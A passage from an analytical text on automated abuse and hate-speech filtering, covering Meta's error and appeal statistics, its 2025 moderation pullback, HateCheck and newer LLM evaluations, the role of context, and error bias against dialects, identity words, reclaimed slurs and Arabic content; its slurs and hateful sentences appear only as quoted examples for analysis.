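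This figure covers images and video as well as text, and decisions by human reviewers as well as by software, so it isn't the precision of Meta's text filters. It also covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions, by Meta's description.

Precision averaged over all of Meta's removals depends mostly on the types of content it removes most. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam but only 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassment and 3.4 million of hateful conduct, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If the sample used to measure precision has similar proportions, then even if half of all removals for hateful conduct were wrong, those errors would lower the overall figure by less than half a percentage point.

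Nightingale wrote in The Post Millennial that Meta's percentages for the third quarter of 2025 represented more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

Quarterly averages can hide short failures, such as the bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives. Suppose Meta normally makes 90 correct removals for every 10 wrong ones. Doubling the wrong ones would lower precision from 90% to about 82% while the bug lasted. If it lasted one week out of thirteen, precision for the whole quarter would still be 89.3%, even though someone who lost a post that week might reasonably think the filter had broken.

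Precision doesn't measure how much abuse a filter misses. Meta could reach almost 100% precision by removing only a few thousand flagrantly abusive posts. The improvement on Instagram might come from better models, or from removing fewer doubtful posts.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The DSA also requires platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated tools. Meta reports an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. This rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

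For ordinary posts and comments on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% to 24.7% depending on the language. Even the lowest of these is above the combined figure of 4.1%, probably because the combined figure also includes accounts. Facebook automatically closed more than 105 million accounts in those six months, and it restored fewer than 1% of all closed accounts after a complaint. Those closures lower the average and have little to do with how accurately a filter classifies comments.

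Restorations after complaints also vary by rule. The table uses Meta's counts of ordinary content on Facebook in the EU over the same six months.

| Rule | Share of removals made by software | Restored per 100 complaints | Restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 | 1.0 |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54 | 12.8 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 | 4.0 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 | 2.5 |
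| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 | 2.8 |
| All rules | 81% | 35 | 3.3 |

The difference in rates is not enough to conclude that Meta enforces its rule on hateful conduct five times as accurately as its rule on fraud. A genuine seller may be able to prove it on appeal, but whether a remark about a religion is an attack may be a matter of judgment, and the second reviewer may simply defer to the first. The rate for spam is low partly because spammers seldom complain.

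Across all rules, Facebook reversed about three in 100 removals after a complaint, while Meta's later global precision figure implies nearly ten mistakes in 100. The figures cover different regions and dates, but the gap suggests that most wrongful removals are never reversed through a complaint.

Comparisons of appeal success rates between platforms are even less reliable. Across all platforms in the EU, users won about 30% of the decisions they contested, by Pingen's count. On Facebook, they won 35% for ordinary content, 23% for closed accounts and only 8% for listings on Marketplace, its section for buying and selling. A platform that moderates mostly sales listings would therefore look better than one that moderates mostly conversation, even if the two were equally careful.

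A platform's overturn rate, the share of its removals reversed on appeal, also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Two platforms might each remove a million comments, 100,000 of them wrongly. If appealing takes one tap on the first, 60% of the wronged authors might appeal and win. If the appeal form is hard to find on the second, only 10% might. Their overturn rates would then be 6% and 1%, so the second would appear six times as accurate. Comparing their filters fairly would require labeling random samples from both platforms under the same rule.

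### The change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using its filters to look for every kind of violation. It would focus them on illegal content and severe violations, and act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. For an unreported minor insult, this is like raising the threshold above 1, so that no score is high enough. Meta also turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds for some of the others. In some cases it required several layers of review before a removal, and it began using LLMs as a second check on some content, according to Tech Policy Press.

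Meta's argument was about false positives. It removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that, excluding its actions against large spam attacks, one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) agreed that the systems made too many mistakes but argued that Meta should therefore build better classifiers. This objection is sensible because a better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives, while a higher threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Ten current and former employees told Platformer that Meta's changes were likely to increase harmful speech substantially. One said that the classifiers Meta was switching off had meaningfully reduced the spread of hate movements.

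Meta acted on 54% less hateful conduct and 35% less bullying in the first quarter of 2025 than in the first quarter of 2024. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that the figure for hateful conduct was the lowest since 2018. Meta loosened its hateful conduct rule at the same time, so thresholds don't account for all of that drop. Spam removals halved from the previous quarter but were only 16% lower than a year earlier.

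Meta also reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States from the previous quarter (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025), and that by the second quarter the reduction was more than 75% on a weekly basis (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025). Engadget noted that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the first figure. If it counted the number of mistakes, halving all removals would halve that number without making the remaining decisions more accurate. Precision may also have improved, from an estimated 80–90% in December 2024 to about 90% in late 2025, but Meta may not have measured the same set of removals both times.

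The effect on prevalence was small by Meta's figures. Bullying and harassment went from 0.06–0.07% of all views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content, most of it presumably pictures and video, rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter. Meta attributed this partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes, and gave the same reason for a further rise in the second quarter.

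Later figures are harder to interpret. Meta attributed another rise in bullying on Facebook, in the third quarter of 2025, largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. In March 2026 Meta said that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, which could make the samples larger and the labels more consistent. But if the measuring model and the filtering model miss the same kinds of abuse, that abuse will be missing from both the removals and the prevalence figure.

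The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside campaign group, found a much larger change. It analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the policy change. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, threats and hate speech both increased more than fourfold. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the rates in the last two columns are more informative than the counts.

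| Type of comment | Count before | Count after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Per comment, threats rose by about two-thirds and hate speech by about 70%, while bullying didn't change. The politicians received four times as many threats in total, which matters to them whatever the rate. But much of the increase came from the larger number of comments, and Meta had also begun to recommend more political content, so the study doesn't show that weaker filtering caused the whole rise.

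The group used LLMs to identify abuse and reported an accuracy of about 79%. If the models had classified 79% of all comments correctly, they would have made more than 1.6 million errors, far more than the roughly 102,000 abusive comments in the table. The figure is more plausibly precision, meaning that people confirmed about 79% of the comments the models flagged. In that case, the comparison between the two periods holds as long as precision and recall were similar in both.

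User reports did not make up for the reduced filtering. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a removal, the increase would have offset about 3% of the fall in automatic removals.

Meta questioned the group's conclusions and replied that its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech throughout 2025. Both findings could be correct, because comments addressed to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and even a fourfold increase there could leave the platform's overall average unchanged.

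## Context: when the same words are and are not abuse

A filter's mistakes about abuse cluster in particular kinds of text, but precision and recall count all mistakes equally. Many of these mistakes involve words that can be read as either abusive or acceptable, and the filter either missed the evidence for the correct reading or was never given it.

A text can be ambiguous in at least four ways. A word may have more than one sense. A writer may use an abusive phrase or only mention it, for example by quoting an insult to object to it. The same remark may be teasing between friends but bullying between strangers. A writer may also mean something other than the literal words, as in irony. The examples below are invented.

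| What is open | Acceptable | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | There are too many chinks in their armour. | There are too many chinks in their team. |
| Use or mention | "Belgians are cockroaches" is a vile thing to write. | "Belgians are cockroaches" is a fair thing to write. |
| Relation between speaker and target | You're dead on Saturday! (to a friend, before a tennis match) | You're dead on Saturday! (to a former partner who has moved out) |
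| Irony or implication | So brave of you to post this! (under a friend's account of an illness) | So brave of you to post this! (under a stranger's swimsuit photo) |

A careful reader can tell from the sentence alone which sense of a word is meant and whether the words are a quotation, so a better language model should get those two pairs right. The other two pairs use identical words, so the platform has to give the model information beyond the text.

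### Harmless texts that filters flagged

Thompson's article on Instagram, as reproduced by onzonex, lists three harmless tweets that Thomas Davidson's hate-speech classifier flagged as hateful. One writer was proud to have "only bought 20 fags" over the weekend and to have 40 quid left. As the World Economic Forum explained, "fag" is British slang for a cigarette as well as an American slur for a gay man. A sports fan complained of "too many chinks" in Alabama's armour. The third writer compared the local traffic to "a redneck convoy". "Redneck" refers to people here, but the tone seems amused.

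Davidson and colleagues' classifier counted short runs of words, so a term that usually appeared in hateful tweets raised the score almost regardless of the words around it. They found that it had misjudged a gay man's tweet welcoming an openly queer actor in a leading role. A transformer can use surrounding words to adjust the numbers that represent an ambiguous word such as "fags", for which "bought", "20" and "quid" are strong evidence that the writer meant cigarettes.

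Filters can also mistake quotation for abuse. Instagram employees entered lines from Kanye West's song "Famous" into the company's DeepText filter, and it banned all of them, according to Business Insider's *Instagram's abuse-fighting AI system has trouble with Kanye West lyrics*. A fan who posts a lyric is repeating someone else's insult and probably isn't insulting anyone.

### HateCheck

An ordinary test set contains few such cases, so a filter can fail on nearly all of them and still score well. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote their own test sentences, each aimed at one possible weakness. They listed 59 abilities a filter might need, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that systems flagged people for quoting hateful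 posts to criticise them. The team kept 29 abilities for which it could write sentences with a clear label. It left out anything that depends on the surrounding conversation, and also humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

Eighteen of the tests consist of hateful sentences. The other eleven consist of acceptable sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". The team generated most of the sentences from templates, inserting seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 sentences. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728.

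The team tested four filters. Two were versions of BERT, an early transformer, one trained on Davidson's tweets and the other on a separate collection of about 100,000 tweets. The other two were commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, the team used its score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of sentences each filter classified correctly. Random guessing would get 50%.

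| Test | Correct answer | BERT (Davidson's tweets) | BERT (other tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Implied insults to a group | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless words that look like slurs | acceptable | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Swearing without hate | acceptable | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
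| Negated hate | acceptable | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | acceptable | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | acceptable | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| All hateful sentences | hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All acceptable sentences | acceptable | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective wrongly flagged 128 of the 133 sentences that negated something hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It also flagged 146 of the 173 that quoted hate to denounce it. SiftNinja labeled almost everything acceptable, so it made far fewer of these errors but caught just 9% of the hateful sentences.

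All four filters handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they didn't simply flag every rude word. Perspective and the two BERT models mostly failed when a hateful phrase was negated or quoted. Röttger and colleagues thought gaps in the training data were a likely cause and suggested training the models on more examples of negated hate and counter-speech. They also warned against reading too much into good scores, because passing a test shows only that a filter lacks one specific weakness.

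*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. It omits the slur look-alikes, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia.

### The same tests on models from 2026

In September 2026, Wang and Song, in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave the English sentences to four LLMs: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The LLMs' balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. In the original test, Perspective had scored about 69%, the BERT models 56% and 57%, and SiftNinja 48%.

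The failure on quoted hate has therefore mostly disappeared, at least for sentences this simple. Wang and Song report this problem only for MiniMax, which wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quoting sentences. Perspective had classified only 27 of them correctly. MiniMax's explanations mentioned that the writer was quoting, but it still flagged the sentences because of the derogatory phrase.

Wang and Song give no separate score for negation, but their totals imply that each model correctly classified more than half of the acceptable sentences containing negation. This holds even if every mistake on an acceptable sentence that they don't otherwise explain involved negation. The better BERT model had got 13% right.

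All four LLMs got the same 26 sentences wrong. Of these, 24 targeted an individual or a group that HateCheck's definition of hate speech doesn't protect, as in "You are human garbage". The models labeled this hate speech, which it isn't under HateCheck's definition, but a platform would probably remove it under its bullying rule.

A more serious problem is missed hate against women. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The sentence is ambiguous, since "women like you" addresses one person and describes a group. Across identical templates, Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

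The test sentences have been public for years, so the LLMs' training data may have included them. Real counter-speech is also less clear-cut than HateCheck's examples. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) found that models often misclassified opposition to sexism in political discussions as harmful, often with high confidence. One likely reason is that people who oppose abuse often adopt its confrontational style. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet that used a homophobic slur to attack someone else's racism. The tweet is both counter-speech and abuse, so a filter that recognised the counter-speech would still have to deal with the abuse.

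Exempting every quotation would create a loophole. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that people can mention hateful language to hide their own intentions. Someone might write, "I'd never call Belgians cockroaches, but you can see why people do."

### Abuse without a hostile word

Thompson's example of a hostile sentence made of neutral words was "Only whites should have rights". A keyword list would miss it, but the writer states the claim openly, and a model that represents whole sentences can learn to recognise it. Abuse is harder to detect when the writer states one thing and implies another. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) describes these two cases as degrees of implicit toxicity.

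HateCheck tested filters on simple implied hate, such as the statement that a group belongs in a zoo. Perspective caught 85% of these statements, compared with 98.6% of sentences that openly dehumanised a group. One BERT model caught 71% of the implied statements and 91% of the open ones, and the other caught 61% and 81%.

For more realistic material, many researchers use Latent Hatred, a collection of 22,056 tweets from American extremist accounts. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), 6,346 of them contain implicit hate, and each of these is paired with a plain statement of what it implies. *SMARTER* (2025) lists irony as one of the collection's six categories of implicit hate, which also include stereotypes and intimidation. But the tweets stand alone, so researchers can't use them to test implications that depend on an earlier comment.

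The ToxiREX dataset keeps the conversation around each comment. Schouten and colleagues started with nearly 4.5 million Reddit comments in six languages, connected to major events such as the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. They cut the discussions into short chains of replies and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to flag chains that contained toxic language. It flagged about 10% of them. Native speakers then labelled just under 3,000 comments for testing, with the original post and the chain in view, while GPT-4o labelled another 125,000 for training.

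Annotators labelled each implication in parts, recording whom the comment was about, whether it implied a situation, a quality or a way of behaving, and whether the writer believed, wanted or intended it. A threat, for instance, is an intention to put someone in a bad situation in the future. "I know which bus you take home" states only a fact, but after a quarrel a reader can infer a target ("you"), a situation (an unwelcome meeting) and the writer's apparent intention to bring it about.

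Models did better than chance at this task but left a lot of room for improvement. Some of the apparent disagreements between annotators were defensible alternative readings, so there was not always one right answer. The real problem may be harder than the test, because GPT-4o selected the material and any chain whose implications it missed entirely never reached the annotators. Schouten and colleagues expected few such losses because LLMs tend to label too much text as toxic.

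Some implications are easier than others. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) separates shallow implicit hate, whose hidden meaning has become public knowledge, from hate that depends on the target or the context. Simple classifiers can deal with the shallow kind. Metaphor has been difficult even for LLMs, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o often misread it. Newer models may do better. (Writers also invent coded words specifically to get past filters, which is a problem of evasion.)

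### What the thread adds

The obvious remedy is to give the model the surrounding conversation. "Great argument!" reads as a compliment on its own, but not on the Wikipedia talk page where it was a reply to someone who had just called another editor "inherently stupid".

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often context changes whether people judge a comment toxic. They gave the same 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of raters and showed only one group the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The majority's label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context judged nine of these toxic and four acceptable.

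The effect looks small because nearly all the comments were harmless with or without context. Raters who saw the context called 16 comments toxic, and nine of those had looked acceptable to the raters who didn't. The sample is tiny, and two groups of raters would disagree about some comments even with the same information. But the difference also appeared in a larger experiment, where raters called 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw the context and 0.6% of another 10,000 when they didn't.

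Classifiers gained much less from context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of adding the preceding comment, including processing it with a second network and joining the two texts, but none consistently improved the results. Joining the texts raised Perspective's ranking score from 79.3% to 81.9%, which could have been chance. The models trained on labels made with context had only about 90 toxic comments to learn from, and context probably mattered in fewer comments than that.

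A test on ordinary comments can also hide a real gain from context. If context matters for 5% of comments, and supplying it cuts a model's error rate on those from 40% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by only one percentage point. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) concluded that the benefit may show only in datasets with enough context-sensitive comments.

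Later experiments have reported larger gains, but some of these are hard to interpret. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 153,144 Twitter replies. A BERT model that used only the reply had an F1 score of 0.70 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1). Adding the text of the tweet being answered didn't change the score. It rose to 0.82 when the team also added features such as counts of abusive words and measures of sentiment, but some of those features described the reply itself. The labels also came from Perspective, which scores a comment without its thread, so a classifier had little to gain from understanding the thread. *Context Matters* also cites an experiment on replies to newspapers' tweets, where including the newspaper's tweet raised F1 by an average of 4.2 points out of 100.

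LLMs can read a whole thread without special training, but they may misinterpret it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared LLM and human labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people considered acceptable, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

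This bias distorts the results when Haiku's labels are used to study whole conversations. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising as a thread goes on, while the human labels show it falling slightly. Showing Haiku the preceding comment increased the discrepancy among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of depth.

Most of these human labels came from raters who had seen each comment alone, so a model with more information could in principle be right where its labels differ from theirs. But Yue and Vance also had labels for 9,903 replies from people who had seen the preceding comment. Replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be labeled toxic as replies to acceptable ones when raters hadn't seen the preceding comment, and 3.36 times as likely when they had. For every LLM in the study, adding the preceding comment lowered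 this ratio. Models may rate a rude reply as milder when the input includes the rude comment that provoked it.

### Who is speaking to whom

An interviewee in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) said that friends would not mind being called "bitch" but a stranger would. Instagram's 2017 filter for offensive comments based its scores on the commenter's history and relationship with the person who had posted, as well as the words, and a stranger's comment was more likely to get a bad score than a friend's.

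Treating messages more leniently when people know each other is a sensible default, but closeness can also make a remark worse. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to collect and label messages for 15 days. The study focused on 5,092 messages that the young people found toxic and adults didn't. The participants tolerated more from family, partners and friends than from strangers, but when they did find a message from someone close toxic, they tended to rate it as more dangerous, especially if it came from a relative. A filter that lowers the score for people who know each other would therefore miss some of the most harmful messages.

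Li and colleagues also gave LLMs the sender of each message and other details, such as the young person's age. This improved detection overall but led the models to overestimate the risk of some messages.

The account's past behaviour can also help. According to *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), human moderators often leave their queue to look up an author's history because they need it to make an informed decision. For repeated, unwanted contact, history may be the main evidence. Data about the target's account seems less useful. In the experiment by Alharthi and colleagues, classifiers that used only facts such as the target's number of followers scored between 0.17 and 0.34, and adding those facts to the other features made almost no difference.

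### The privacy cost, and what no record contains

A platform might have to examine two users' private messages to distinguish a joke between friends from a threat. It can't know in advance which comments will be ambiguous, so it would need to keep everyone's messages available, including those of people who never abuse anybody. It would also have to process the target's messages along with the suspect's. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the platform can't read them.

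*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which an LLM reads a private conversation and decides whether the last message is harassment. The researchers withheld the examples in their instructions because they came from participants' real conversations. The instructions also told the model not to "overthink" sarcasm or manipulation and never to use the word "imply" in its reasoning, presumably because it had been finding hidden meanings in ordinary chat. This discouraged the model from looking for implications, even though it had the context needed to detect implicit abuse.

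Even with unlimited access, a platform would have no record of what happened at school that morning, the tone two people usually take with each other, or what a writer privately meant. Two accounts that exchange fifty messages a day may belong to close friends, or to a person and their controlling partner who demands constant replies. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) goes further and argues that toxicity depends on how a particular audience receives a message in its context, so the text alone has no toxicity to measure.

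With the bus remark, the thread might show the quarrel but not that the writer had been waiting at the stop the day before. The target would know that, so a report from the target can be better evidence than anything the platform has stored, if the form leaves room to explain and someone reads the explanation.

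## Unequal errors: dialects, identity words and languages

Filters often misclassify slang, jokes and quotations, so they make more mistakes on posts by people who use them more. Errors are unequal when the false-positive or false-negative rate differs between groups. The groups may be speakers of different dialects or languages, or the people a comment is about, such as women or Muslims.

Overall accuracy may not show how a filter's errors differ between groups. Suppose a filter classifies 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 100 comments in each set are abusive.

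| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable comments removed | 45 of 900 (5%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| Abusive comments missed | 5 of 100 (5%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The filter is five times as likely to remove an acceptable comment from someone in group A as one from someone in group B. It is also much less likely to remove abuse posted by members of group B, which harms the people they target.

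### Identity words

Early toxicity classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments.

About 10% of the comments were toxic, so in 10,000 comments, roughly 50 would contain "gay" and 29 of those would be toxic. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of abuse would be right about most of those 50. Jigsaw's convolutional network could have learned to use the surrounding words instead, but it had too few friendly comments containing "gay" to learn from.

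Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless; they checked 1,000 and found that 99.5% were. For each identity word that appeared too often in toxic comments, they added enough passages containing the word to bring its toxic share down to the average. They did this separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short.

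The researchers tested the rebalanced classifier on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". The differences in false-positive rates between identity words shrank by about 29%. Adding the same number of random passages instead didn't shrink them, so the improvement came from the balancing. The classifier's ranking score on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

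Commercial services still had the problem years later. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries in 2024 to moderation services from Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, a Google service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were. The services also missed a lot of implied hate. On the same partly machine-written collection, Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable texts but missed 75% of the toxic ones.

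Newer LLMs have largely stopped treating identity words as evidence of abuse, at least in simple sentences. Wang and Song found that most of the differences in false positives between groups on the HateCheck test disappeared when they compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. The differences in the full test came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

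The models' failure to recognise some hate against women is harder to fix. Hy4 missed it in 30 templates. In 22 of them, it described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but described the same sentence about at least one other group as an attack on a protected group. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech even created a new gap. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and one model stopped recognising some of the hate against them.

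### African American English

Bias can also come from how people write, whatever the subject. Many Black Americans use the dialect African American English, both in speech and on social media. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, a score of 95%.

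Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on Davidson's tweets and another on a separate collection of about 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The last column gives the share of tweets that the classifier labeled offensive or abusive when the raters had not.

| Training tweets | Dialect of test tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive or abusive |
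|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| Davidson's | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Other collection | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Other collection | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The second classifier was almost equally accurate on both dialects because it was too lenient on White-aligned tweets and too harsh on African American English. Of the tweets that raters had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, it called 30.5% of the White-aligned ones harmless, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, probably because raters had called most of those tweets offensive, so a guess of "offensive" was usually correct.

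The 46.3% figure doesn't apply to everyday conversation, because Davidson's team collected only tweets containing listed hate terms. On more general collections of tweets, both classifiers were more than twice as likely to label African American English offensive or abusive. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets was also 1.5 times as likely to label tweets offensive when they were by self-identified African Americans. These comparisons assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections and found that all the classifiers were biased against African American English.

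The false-positive rates in the table may understate the problem, because they are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. Sap and colleagues tested this by collecting new ratings of 1,351 tweets. Raters who saw only the tweet called African American English tweets offensive to anyone in 42.5% of ratings. The share was 33.1% among raters who were also told the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Considering race also made raters less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves, with the share falling from 26.9% to 18.0%.

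The tweets had the same wording in every group, so at least some of the "offensive" labels depended on what raters knew or assumed about the writer. However, some raters may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of all raters were White.

The evidence on LLMs is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score possible answers while an LLM is being trained. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in African American English than for those in mainstream English. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), emotion-recognition models falsely detected anger and disgust more often in the dialect, and GPT-4o-mini missed joy at 3.5 to 4 times the usual rate. Neither study tested an abuse filter, but a filter built on a model that mistakes a dialect for anger could easily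 make similar errors.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them and now use them to express friendship or pride. Perspective was bad at recognising this. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes in which a significant number of prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

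*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight LLM-based systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men and a slur for women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed sense. The systems' agreement with the majority of these raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. The systems did best on the slur for women and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was below zero.

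WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This safety model was designed mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, so the test was somewhat unfair, but other systems also did poorly. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The models in the study date from around 2024, so newer ones may do better.

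The definitions helped some models and made others worse. When ShieldGemma, a Google model, was given an extra sentence saying that reclaimed language doesn't break the rule, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart.

The community raters had an advantage because they were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. A platform usually doesn't know whether the writer does. It could ask users for their race or sexual orientation, but many would reasonably refuse, and a harasser could lie.

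### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

Errors can also be unequal because a platform has a classifier for one language but not for another. BSR, a consultancy hired by Meta, reviewed the company's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Its September 2022 report found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and had left up more violating content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one for Hebrew. Without one, Hebrew posts avoided wrongful removal by such a classifier, but people targeted by Hebrew abuse were less protected.

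BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and some of the training labels probably came from reviewers who didn't understand it well. Reviewers of Hebrew content were much more likely to know the language and the local context.

Some of the difference came from Meta's rules and a human mistake rather than from classifiers. Meta's rule against praising terrorist organisations, which partly reflects American law, had no exception for praising how such organisations governed. Palestinians in Gaza, which Hamas governed, were therefore more likely to break it. A contract worker also mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, which hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

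BSR found no evidence of intentional bias. Because it had no data on how common violations were in each language, it could compare wrongful removals per user but not the two languages' false-positive or false-negative rates.

In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024 it had begun sending Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect. Citing limited resources, it decided not to measure how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic content. Without these measurements, neither Meta nor outsiders can tell whether the company misses more hate against some groups than others.

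### A day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made a more systematic comparison using tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022. It drew random samples of 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and from each of four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled every tweet. Unlike most test collections, the samples contained hate at ordinary rates, between 0.2% and 1.7% of tweets.

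The team scored models by average precision, which averages a filter's precision over all levels of recall. Across models, languages and countries, the average score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay's tweets. At most 2% of HateDay's tweets were hateful, so a filter that ranked them at random would score about 2% at most.

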